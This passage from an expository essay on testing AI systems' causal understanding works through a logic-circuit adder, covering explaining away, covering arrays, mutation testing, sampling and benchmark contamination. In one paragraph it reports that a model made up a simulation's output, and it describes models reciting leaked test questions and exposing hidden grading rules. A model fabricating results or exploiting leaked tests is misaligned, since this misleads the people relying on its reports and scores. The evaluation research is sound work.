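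There were eleven such questions, set in sociology, economics and meteorology. The researchers chose subjects that the students were unlikely to know much about, and varied the direction of the effects, so that some students read that high urbanization causes *low* mobility.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, all since replaced by newer models. The problems don't state how common the causes are or how strongly they act, so no single number is correct. But the answers should show three patterns: the effect should become more likely as more causes are present, the two causes should be independent when nothing is known about the effect, and one cause should explain away the other when the effect is present.

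People and all four models showed the expected pattern on forward questions. They differed on the others:

| | Explained away? | Treated the causes as independent? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Weakly | No, one cause made the other seem likelier |
| GPT-4o | Yes, most strongly | Nearly, with a small error in the opposite direction |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes, more than people | Closest to independence |
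| GPT-3.5 | No | No, with a larger error than people |
| Gemini Pro | No | No, with a larger error than people |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged that when the effect was present, finding one cause made the other more likely. They seem to have assumed that all three variables tend to occur together. If the test had contained only forward questions, these two models would have shown the same basic pattern as the other two.

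The researchers also fitted a causal model's base rates and causal strengths to each reasoner, then compared its predictions with the reasoner's answers. The correlations were 0.89 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for people, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Gemini Pro. The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle, while the language models typed a number. The language models also seem to have used more of their own knowledge of economics, weather and society.

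Weak explaining away can be correct. Dettki and colleagues measure explaining away by how much more likely one cause is when the other is absent than when it is present, given that the effect occurred. In the adder, with A and B as the causes and Y as the effect, this difference is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. For an OR gate with two independent, equally likely inputs, it is 1/2. If each cause instead produces the effect only half the time, and something unmentioned also produces it half the time, the correct probabilities are about 0.60 when the other cause is absent and 0.54 when it is present, a difference of only 0.06. The difference in people's answers was about 0.09, which could be reasonable if they assumed weak causes and many unmentioned ones.

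People also departed from the norm by treating one cause as evidence for the other when they knew nothing about the effect. This is harder to defend, because the problems presented the causes as independent, whatever their base rates or strengths. A student could still object that urbanization and irreligion might share a cause that the story left out.

Later models mostly avoid both patterns. A follow-up, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found that 27 of 30 language models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. OpenAI's o3 also treated the causes as perfectly independent. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) then replaced the variables' names with random strings, so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about religion or interest rates, and added irrelevant sentences to some problems. The irrelevant sentences weakened explaining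 away in many models, but asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers under every condition.

In the same study, most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient for the effect, while people gave more weight to possible unmentioned causes. The problems included no instruction about whether to consider such causes. Stronger explaining away therefore shows that a model follows the stated causal structure closely, but not necessarily that it reasons better about an actual society.

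Models from 2026 also do well on explaining-away questions that have a definite answer. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a program that generates causal problems with stated probabilities. On explaining away, GPT-3.5 scored 40%, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 97%, or 98% when allowed to reason first. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 92% after training on surface features such as the wording of the question and the size of the first few numbers. A high score does not by itself show that a model understands why one cause makes another less likely.

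### Are backward questions harder?

Some direct evidence suggests that language models are worse at reasoning from effects to causes than from causes to effects. *RFCLLM* (2026) tests them on the rules of internet protocols, which specify how a network connection moves from one state to another. Average accuracy was 0.80 for naming the next state and 0.44 for naming the previous state or states. The lowest forward score, 0.71, was above the highest backward score, 0.58. But several previous states can lead to the same next state, so a backward answer may have more parts to get right, which may explain part of the gap.

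*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference with syllogisms, which are short arguments built from statements about categories, such as "all whales are mammals". Models were generally worse at finding a hypothesis than at drawing a conclusion.

The gap can nearly disappear when models are given all the probabilities and have room to calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein, whose hidden properties affect the results of experiments. They gave models the initial probability of each class, the exact rules and the results so far, and asked for the updated probability of each class. This task is abduction, and the researchers could calculate the posterior.

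Without a reasoning mode, the newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, they came close to the exact posterior in the simpler worlds, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In harder worlds, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to use a simulation but made up the output. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

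Models may also have trouble revising an abduction as evidence arrives. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) had eight models identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks, with the evidence spread over four to six turns. The models named a suspect after each turn and rarely changed their first choice. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' reasoning modes for this task, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter a great deal. An examiner could run a small version of this test with the adder by revealing that Y is 1, then that B is 1, then that C is 1. The probability that A is 1 should fall from 3/4 to 2/3 to 1/2.

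### Choosing fair backward questions

A program that can only run the adder's gates forward would correctly answer every question about X and Y when given the inputs, but it couldn't infer A from X and Y. Backward questions can reveal this limitation, which no number of forward questions would detect. However, a system may also fail backward questions because it is poor at abduction rather than because its model of the circuit is wrong.

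Backward questions are fair if they have a single correct answer, but using only those can leave very little to test in the adder. If the examiner gives both outputs and asks for all three inputs, only two cases have a unique answer: all inputs at 0 and all inputs at 1. A system could get both right by copying the value of X into A, B and C, without understanding the adder.

Questions are better when the examiner also gives some of the inputs. If the examiner gives A, B and X, then C has exactly one possible value in each of the eight rows of the truth table. For example, if A, B and X are all 1, then P is 0, so C must be 1. Copying one of the given values won't give the right answer in all eight rows, because C depends on all three.

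Alternatively, a test can keep the ambiguous questions, state how often each input occurs, and make the posterior the correct answer. Salimi and colleagues instead had another language model mark most free-form explanations right or wrong by comparing them with one reference explanation. If the evidence supports two explanations equally well, a system can lose the point for giving the one that doesn't match the reference.

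When nobody knows the base rates, an examiner can still compare a system's answers to two related questions, as Dettki and colleagues did. If the inputs are independent and their frequencies are strictly between 0 and 1, learning that B is 1 should lower the probability that A is 1 when Y is known to be 1, and raise it when P is known to be 0. Asking both pairs of questions would catch a system that always moves its answer in the same direction.

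## Which variables and causal relations should the tests cover?

A question that gives P and C and asks for X tests a single gate. The answer doesn't show whether the system understands the carry, so an examiner needs a suite, meaning a set of items chosen to complement each other.

Bieger and Thórisson require each item in such a suite to have a causal chain between the given variables and the queried one. That chain must run at least partly through the phenomenon under test. If the phenomenon is the production of the carry (G, H and Y), the question about X from P and C doesn't qualify, because its chain includes none of those three variables. The suite as a whole should cover every variable of the phenomenon and all its relations, both among its own variables and with things outside it.

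The adder has eight variables and ten arrows, two into each gate. To test an outward relation, an examiner can connect its carry to a second adder in the next column. The examiner might then ask for the second adder's X when A and B are 1 and C is 0 in the first adder, and A and B are both 0 in the second. The answer is 1, the carry from the first adder. Some questions test both kinds of relation. For example, a question that gives P and C and asks for H tests an inward relation of the adder and an outward relation of the XOR gate that produces P.

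According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), a missing arrow in a causal graph means that one variable definitely has no direct effect on another. The adder's eight variables form 56 ordered pairs, 46 of which have no arrow. To check whether a system wrongly infers an arrow from G to X, an examiner can ask whether X would change if somebody forced G from 0 to 1 and left P and C alone.

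### Too many questions to ask them all

Suppose each item queries one variable. There are eight to choose from, and the item can either give or withhold each of the other seven. That makes

8 × 2⁷ = 1,024

choices of what to give and what to ask. Each of the other seven variables can be 0, 1 or withheld, so once the examiner also chooses values, there are 8 × 3⁷ = 17,496 items, though some describe states that cannot occur, such as G and H both being 1. Questions about timing would add many more. With twenty variables instead of eight, there would be more than ten million choices before anyone picked a value.

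Bieger and Thórisson object to giving A, B and C every time and asking for X and Y. Eight such questions would cover all the input combinations and involve every gate, but a failure would show only that some understanding is probably missing, not which part. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, they and their colleagues make the same point about judging a tennis player by the final score, which is easy but discards most of the information in the match.

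### Finding a faulty carry

Suppose a system predicts that the carry Y always equals G, ignoring the effect of H, but has the right rule for every other variable, including H. It is wrong about Y whenever H is 1, which happens in two of the eight rows of the truth table, so a random choice of inputs would expose the error one time in four.

In 448 of the 1,024 choices, Y is neither given nor predicted. None of these can expose the error, because the system's model of the other seven variables is perfect. The 128 choices in which the system predicts Y can all expose it, provided the given values don't rule out H being 1. In the other 448, Y is given and the system predicts another variable. Many of these can also expose the error. For example, given only that Y is 1, the system predicts that A is certainly 1, because in its model a carry requires both A and B, but the correct probability is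 3/4.

Wrong predictions of Y can show that a system has made an error without showing which one. Suppose a second system treats H as depending on G and C instead of P and C, and a third treats the first XOR gate as an AND gate, so its P is wrong. Both predict that Y equals G for all eight input combinations, as does the system that ignores H. Asking for X as well would identify the system with the wrong P, but the other two would still give identical answers for X and Y on all inputs.

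Separate questions about each gate tell all three apart:

| Question | Correct answer | Ignores H | Gets H from G and C | Takes P for an AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. What is Y? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0. What is P? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P = 1, C = 1. What is H? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G = 0, H = 1. What is Y? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The system that ignores H predicts H correctly from P and C but then gets Y wrong from G and H, so its mistake must be in the last step. The examiner should word the question about Y as an intervention ("somebody sets G to 0 and H to 1"), because that combination is impossible in two of the faulty models.

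Each of the five gates has two inputs and therefore four input combinations, so twenty questions of this kind test every gate's rule completely and cover all ten arrows. The suite still needs some longer questions, because a system could know all five rules and make mistakes when combining them.

### Covering arrays

Twenty questions are enough for the adder because each rule has only two inputs. When a rule has ten, testing all its combinations may cost too much. Software testers face the same problem, and one of their solutions is the covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t variables appears at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains the method in a guide for software developers, NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010). Applied to prediction tests, it has five steps:

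1. List the variables and the values each can take, grouping continuous values into a few ranges.
2. Choose t, the largest number of variables whose joint effects the suite must catch.
3. List every combination of values for every set of t variables.
4. Choose tests until each combination on the list appears in at least one of them. (Software can do this.)
5. Work out the correct answer to every test.

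For the adder's three inputs with t = 2, the list has twelve entries, because there are three pairs of inputs and each pair has four combinations of values. Each test covers three entries, one for each pair. The four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, with the inputs written in the order A, B, C, cover all twelve.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of variables. In NIST's example, a word processor has ten settings, such as bold and italic, that can each be on or off. The settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of any three settings. So few are enough because each test covers one combination for each of the 120 sets of three settings.

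A covering array can still miss an error that depends on more than t variables. The four tests above catch the faulty carry model twice, at 011 and 101. The only other set of four tests that covers every pair of input values is 001, 010, 100 and 111. It misses the fault because the error appears only when A and B differ and C is 1, a condition on all three inputs. With t = 3, the covering array consists of all eight rows.

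But if the examiner can give the values of internal variables, the same fault depends on only two variables, because G = 0 and H = 1 always reveal it. An examiner who can ask about internal variables may therefore need only a much smaller t.

### How many variables does a fault involve?

The evidence for a small t comes from records of real software faults. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. According to NIST, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two or fewer were enough for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%. The paper also reviewed earlier work on medical device recalls. Only 109 of 342 recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of those 109, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions.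 In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six.

NIST concludes that most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. But it warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a program's bugs, or more, and recommends covering combinations of four to six variables when a lot depends on the result. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, adds that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

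Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events and whose variables have only a few possible values. The adder with delays can violate the first condition, because its outputs depend on when the inputs changed as well as on their current values.

Another reason for caution with AI is that a neural network's mistake may depend on many weak influences at once, including the wording of the question. A programmer's mistake, by contrast, is often in code that runs only under particular conditions, which a tester can count.

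In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) looked for failures of this kind in four small models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the photographs in 20 ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations. Of the questions that the two models from the Qwen family got right under each change alone, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination. Covering arrays of 25 tests, which paired every type and strength of change with every other, found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Trying the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and an order based on where other models had failed found about 80%.

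Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) report a more encouraging result in *TestifAI*. They used the accuracy of image and text classifiers under one or two changes to predict accuracy under three or four, with an overall error below 7%. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's finding, because it concerns average accuracy rather than which individual questions fail. In Wan and Wang's tests, fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed for those Qwen questions, so average accuracy would have been above 99%.

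Neither study tested causal reasoning, and both changed how a question was presented rather than the values of a causal system's variables. Still, they give little reason to assume that the NASA percentages apply to AI. A covering array is a sensible way to spread questions over a large phenomenon, but an AI system that passes those questions may well fail on combinations the array leaves out.

### Mutation testing

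An item can also involve a relation without testing it. Suppose A, B and C are all 1 and the query is Y. The arrow from H to Y lies on a path from the inputs to the query, so someone using a checklist would count it as covered. But G is 1, which makes Y 1 regardless of H, so a system that ignores H still gets the item right. Code coverage, which measures how much of a program runs during testing, has the same limitation. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) points out that coverage shows that code ran, but not how well anyone checked what it did.

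Mutation testing directly measures how well a suite of questions detects errors in a model. The examiner starts with a correct model of the phenomenon and makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error. The examiner uses each mutant to answer every question in the suite. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of the mutant's answers differs from the correct model's. The suite's mutation score is the percentage of mutants it kills. For each mutant that survives, the examiner may need to add a question that detects its error.

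The adder has three types of gate and five gates, so replacing one gate at a time with each of the other two types produces ten mutants. Four suites do as follows:

| Suite | Mutants killed | Catches the faulty carry? |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y from inputs 000, 011, 101, 110 | 7 of 10 | Yes |
| X and Y from inputs 001, 010, 100, 111 | 8 of 10 | No |
| X and Y from all eight inputs | 9 of 10 | Yes |
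| The twenty questions about single gates | 10 of 10 | Yes |

The second suite scores higher than the first but misses the faulty carry. All ten mutants swap one gate for another, whereas the faulty carry model leaves out an arrow. If the examiner adds ten mutants in which a gate's output doesn't depend on one of its inputs, the second suite detects nine of them and misses only the faulty carry. A mutation score is therefore reliable only if the examiner's list covers the plausible mistakes.

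In ordinary software, mutants resemble real faults fairly well. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, tests that caught the fault also caught mutants that earlier tests had missed. Matching another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% matched no mutant. Petrović and colleagues studied almost 15 million mutants at Google. Developers who saw mutants that tests had missed wrote more tests, and over time their tests caught more of the new mutants too.

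Nobody has comparable figures for the mistakes AI systems make about causal systems. An examiner could start by collecting wrong answers from several AI systems, working out which faulty rules would produce them, and adding those rules to the list of mutants.

The mutant that survives all eight input combinations replaces the OR gate at Y with an XOR gate. The two gates' outputs differ only when both inputs, G and H, are 1, which never happens once the circuit has settled. The original and the mutant are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same predictions for everything observed without intervention. A test can tell them apart by asking what Y would be if G and H were both forced to 1.

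A question about timing also distinguishes the correct model from the mutant. Suppose every gate takes one step, the circuit has settled with A and C at 1 and B at 0, and B switches to 1 at time 0. At time 1, G has become 1 and H is still 1. The correct model therefore predicts that Y stays at 1, while the mutant predicts that Y drops to 0 at time 2 and then recovers.

The adder's mutants always give the same answer to the same question, but AI systems may not. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants of workflows in which several AI agents share a job, for example by removing a rule that barred one agent from using a tool. They ran each test three times on both the original and the mutant and took a majority vote, so that a chance difference would be less likely to count as a kill. The best of three ordinary test suites killed only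 72% of the mutants when the researchers compared which agents and tools had been active, and 56% when they looked for forbidden uses of a tool. An examiner designing a suite of prediction tests can avoid repeating each test by using simple programs as mutants, but needs to repeat them when the AI system itself takes the test.

### Gates or transistors?

An examiner has to choose a level of description before deciding whether the tests cover "all" the variables. Bieger and Thórisson point out that somebody can understand a circuit as logic gates or as electronic components. The circuit can also be described at a lower level, through chemistry and physics, or at a higher level, through its use in a larger machine.

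An engineer can predict every value in the adder's truth table without knowing what a transistor is. A question about the voltage at one transistor would therefore test a different phenomenon, and a wrong answer shouldn't count against a claim that the engineer understands the logic. The transistor level also has far more variables. If each of the five gates contained, say, six transistors that could be on or off, there would be about 16 billion ways to choose one of those thirty variables to ask about and any number of the others to give.

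Two circuits can be the same at one level of description and different at another. For example, an OR gate built from an AND gate and three NOT gates has three internal variables that an OR gate described as a single unit lacks. An examiner who wants to ask about those variables has to say how the gate is built. It usually makes sense to choose the coarsest level at which the claim can be tested, and to use a finer level only where an answer looks suspicious.

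### Variables that nobody can see

Bieger and Thórisson also suggest giving and querying only observable variables. This seems to conflict with covering every variable, since P, G and H are inside the adder and someone watching its terminals would see only A, B, C, X and Y. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* recommends including every relevant variable in the causal graph, even those nobody can observe or control. But the examiner's graph can include variables that would be unfair to ask about.

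Whether a question about H is fair depends on what the system knows. If the examiner has stated the circuit's rules, the system can work out H's value even if nobody measures it. A system that has only watched the terminals can't distinguish this circuit from one that replaces H with a variable that is 1 whenever C is 1 and at least one of A and B is 1, because both circuits give the same outputs for every input. But when all three inputs are 1, the replacement is 1 and H is 0, so the system could answer a question about H wrongly after drawing a reasonable conclusion from everything it had seen.

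An examiner can ask about a hidden variable's effects instead of the variable itself. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated world of 27 objects, each with a hidden mass, charge and size. The learning program received only a number for each object and the results of six experiments, two for each hidden variable. For instance, an object's mass determined both how far it stretched a spring and how it moved after a blow. An examiner could test for knowledge of mass without mentioning it, by describing how an object moved after the blow and asking how far it would stretch the spring.

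Suppose each object also had a hidden age that affected none of the six experiments. No system, however intelligent, could infer an object's age from the results. The best possible answer would be how common each age was, so such a variable can't be tested fairly. Before including a hidden variable, an examiner should intervene on it in the true model and check that something observable changes, as Li and colleagues did for the hidden traits in *CIVWORLDBENCH*.

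The check has to cover more than one state. Forcing H from 0 to 1 changes Y when G is 0 but changes neither of the adder's outputs when G is 1, so a question about H's effect is worth asking only when G is 0.

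## How should input values, times and starting states be sampled?

A test suite can cover every variable and arrow of a phenomenon and still test too few values. Bieger and Thórisson point out that an examiner who always gives A, B and C and asks for X and Y still needs a good sample of input values and times. If the adder has settled, there are at most eight input combinations to test. If delays matter, the five gate outputs can start in 32 combinations and the inputs can change at every step. Five steps then allow more than a million histories (32 × 8⁵).

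### Four ways to choose inputs

An exhaustive test covers every possible input. It will find any fault that shows in the answers, but it is possible only when there are few variables and each has few values. Nobody can test every value of a continuous quantity such as temperature.

A random test draws inputs with known probabilities, and the share of wrong answers estimates the system's error rate over all possible inputs. This works however many possible inputs there are, provided the examiner can generate each sampled input and work out the right answer.

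A stratified test divides the inputs into groups and draws some from each, so that rare groups get enough questions. The examiner needs to know the phenomenon well enough to choose useful groups. When estimating an overall error rate, the examiner also has to weight each group's error rate by how common the group is.

In an adversarial test, the examiner searches for inputs that the system will get wrong, using the system's earlier answers or a guess about its mistake. The examiner therefore needs to ask many questions or start with a good guess. Adversarial testing is often the quickest way to find a fault, but the failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the examiner picked the questions for their difficulty.

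Suppose a system has the faulty carry model, which ignores H and so gets Y wrong for two inputs, 011 and 101. Here is how likely four questions about Y are to expose it:

| How the examiner picks four inputs | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|
| At random, allowing repeats | 68% |
| At random, without repeats | 79% |
| One for each possible sum (0, 1, 2 and 3) | 67% |
| One for each combination of P and C | 100% |

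Grouping the inputs by their sum doesn't help, because the group with a sum of 2 contains both inputs that the system gets wrong and one that it gets right. Grouping by P and C always works, because the system is wrong exactly when both are 1. An adversarial examiner who already suspected that the system ignored H would need only one question.

### How many questions are enough?

Each random input has a 3/4 chance of missing the faulty carry, so k independent random inputs all miss it with probability (3/4)ᵏ. This probability is 24% for five inputs, 6% for ten, and below 5% for eleven or more.

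These figures assume that A, B and C are each 1 half the time. If C is 1 only one time in ten, the system is wrong on one input in twenty, and the examiner needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of catching the fault. If C is always 0, no number of questions will reveal it. An examiner could easily make this mistake by taking every question from the rightmost column of a long addition, which never has an incoming carry.

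Now suppose a system passes every question. If its unknown error rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent random questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

When p is 3/n, the right-hand side is e⁻³, which is just under 5%. So if the error rate were 3/n or higher, n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3/n. This limit is 25% after 12 passes and 1% after 300.

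The probability that the system is sound also depends on how common faults were to begin with, so it is not the same as the 95%. If half of all systems had the faulty carry and the rest were perfect, a system that passed twelve questions would have a 3% chance of being faulty. If nine in ten had it, the chance would be 22%.

The rule also applies only to the distribution the examiner sampled. A thousand passes with C at 0 put the error rate below 0.3% only for sums with no incoming carry. The faulty carry model would pass all thousand tests, but it would get about a quarter of the columns wrong in the middle of a long random addition, where C is 1 about half the time.

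Questions that share material are not independent. Xu and colleagues asked each model 1,488 questions about changing grids, made by cutting off each of 248 histories at six different lengths. A model that misreads an early event in a history may get several of its questions wrong, so the researchers kept each history's questions together when they calculated the uncertainty of their scores. If a model had answered every question correctly, they could have safely concluded only that it makes a mistake in fewer than about 1.2% of histories (3/248). Treating all 1,488 questions as independent would have given a limit one-sixth as large (3/1,488).

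### Starting states and times

A starting state should normally be one that the circuit can reach. A running adder never enters 14 of the 32 possible combinations of its five gate outputs, so an examiner who sets each output at random will often choose an unreachable state. P and G can't both be 1, because both depend on the values that A and B had one step earlier. H and X can't both be 1 for a similar reason. If a question starts from an unreachable state, the examiner should word it as an intervention.

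Bieger and Thórisson suggest generating starting states for tests of goal achievement by taking a realistic or empty state and letting random behaviour run for a while. The same method works for prediction. An examiner can set all the adder's gate outputs to 0, feed in random inputs for a few steps and use the resulting state as the starting state.

Every state produced this way is reachable, but some are rare. If the inputs change at random at every step, G and H are both 1 only a sixteenth of the time. Only this condition exposes a model that has an XOR gate in place of the OR gate at Y, and no settled input reveals that mistake. An examiner who asked for the next value of Y from random states would need 47 questions for a 95% chance of catching it, but only one question if they chose the state deliberately. Bieger and Thórisson also use rare states to make goal tests harder. They run several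 random sequences from one starting state and choose a state that seldom occurs as the goal.

It is better to ask mostly about the steps just after an input changes than to spread query times evenly. In the earlier example with delays, nothing changes after time 3, so if an examiner picked times evenly from 1 to 100, a system that ignored the delays would be right on 98% of the questions. A few later questions can still check whether the system predicts that the circuit has settled.

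Xu and colleagues controlled how much their grids changed by keeping a history only if the share of events that altered the grid was within set limits. They also distinguished between errors on cells whose final value differed from their initial value and errors on other cells. A system that copies the initial grid gets all the changed cells wrong. However, a value that changes and then changes back counts as unchanged, as X would in the example with delays. A test still needs some items in which nothing changes, because otherwise a system could do well by always predicting a change.

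### Pairs that differ in one value

Suppose an examiner asks for Y given A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0, then asks again with C = 1. The right answers are 0 and 1, but the faulty carry model answers 0 both times. It gets half marks if the examiner scores each question separately, and no marks if the examiner requires both answers to be right. Requiring both also lowers the chance of succeeding by guessing from 1/2 to 1/4.

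Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *State World Models*, used 50 such pairs to test programs that generate video from an opening image and an instruction. The two versions in each pair had the same image, action and rules, but differed in one fact that the image didn't show. In their example, someone tries to open a locked chest and has the key in only one version. The instruction stated the hidden fact, so the program didn't have to guess it.

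One program, MiniMax-H3, showed the right ending in 66 of 100 clips but got both clips right in only 16 pairs. That leaves 34 correct clips, each from a different pair. The judge, another AI model, did not find that the two endings differed in any of those 34 pairs. Since the two versions required different endings, a program that didn't use the hidden fact and showed the same ending twice could still get one clip right. About half of the program's correct clips are therefore not evidence that it used the hidden fact.

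Even when the instruction also stated the required ending, MiniMax-H3 got only 64% of the pairs right, so many of its failures came from drawing the scene rather than working out what should happen.

A suite also needs pairs of questions in which the changed value doesn't affect the answer. For example, if A and B are both 1, Y is 1 whether C is 0 or 1. A system that changes its answer whenever the question changes would get this pair wrong.

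### A machine that answers from a table

Good sampling does not by itself rule out memorisation. An unexpected question could expose Sloman's imagined programmer, who stored the answers to an expected test. But the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine with a stored answer to every possible question, which no choice of questions would expose.

Block's machine takes a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. It works like this:

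1. Programmers list every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
2. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from that string.
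4. After each further message from the judge, it searches for the strings that match the whole conversation so far and continues in the same way.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He concluded that even a general capacity for sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces the behaviour.

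One objection is that nobody could build this machine. By Block's rough count, an hour-long test would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. But the objection matters a great deal for testing, because examiners only test systems that somebody has built.

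*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues that a test can still provide overwhelming evidence that the system being tested is not such a machine.

The first step infers general ability from a sample. If you throw darts at random at a board and 75% land in the red area, roughly 75% of the board is probably red. Similarly, Shieber calculated that a machine that can handle only half of all possible questions has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than 75 out of 100 random questions right. With 1,000 questions and the same 75% pass mark, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷.

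The second step is about storage. A lookup table needs memory in proportion to the number of answers it holds, and the number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of information they contain. Shieber generously assumed that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits, and estimated that English carries about one bit per character. On those figures, a table covering conversations of only 670 characters, less than a minute of speech, would be too large for the universe to hold. So a machine that can handle random conversations of that length isn't looking up its replies.

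This argument doesn't work for a single adder, because its whole table has only eight rows. But 64 adders in a row can add two 64-bit numbers, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such sums. If a system gets a hundred randomly chosen sums right, its error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. A table with an error rate that low would need to hold at least 97% of the sums, which is far more than any computer could store.

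Block also suggested a hybrid machine with a smaller table and a "bag of tricks", like Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". Shieber's argument is weaker against hybrids. For instance, a program could add any two numbers correctly by storing the adder's eight rows and applying them column by column. Passing the random sums shows that a system has some compact method, but doesn't show which method it has.

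The argument also requires the questions to be random and secret. If a judge sticks to subjects that the machine's programmers prepared for, the result is what Shieber calls a "cooked demo". Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell whether this happened, because only the judge knows how the questions were chosen and who saw them beforehand. Readers of published test scores can't tell either. The machine must also answer without help, because a six-line program can pass two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

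### Leaked questions

Keeping a test secret often fails with trained models, because their training data may include it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check on four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked if the model wrote it out in full with the official answer.

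ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The lower scores aren't exact measures of ability, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway and might remember others that it didn't recite.

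Grading rules can leak too. One task in a test of AI agents required a harmony in the style of Bach, without specifying the vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. An automatic judge flagged hidden rules of this kind in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

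Shieber's point about storage doesn't rule out memorisation here, because the answers to a few hundred questions fit in a very small table. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to memorise 200 public science questions. It outranked GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, on those questions, but lost its lead on new ones.

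Even one copy of a test in the training data can greatly reduce a model's error on that test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the training data of small models. A single copy of the test brought the models' error below the estimated minimum for training on clean data with unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the effect could differ in today's much larger models.

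### Training data that resemble the test

A model can also benefit from training data that contain no exact copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of published training data for the model Olmo 3. They looked for reworded duplicates, which are training examples so close to a test question that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

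The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. When duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training examples, a rate estimated from real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy didn't improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3's accuracy on those puzzles was already close to chance.

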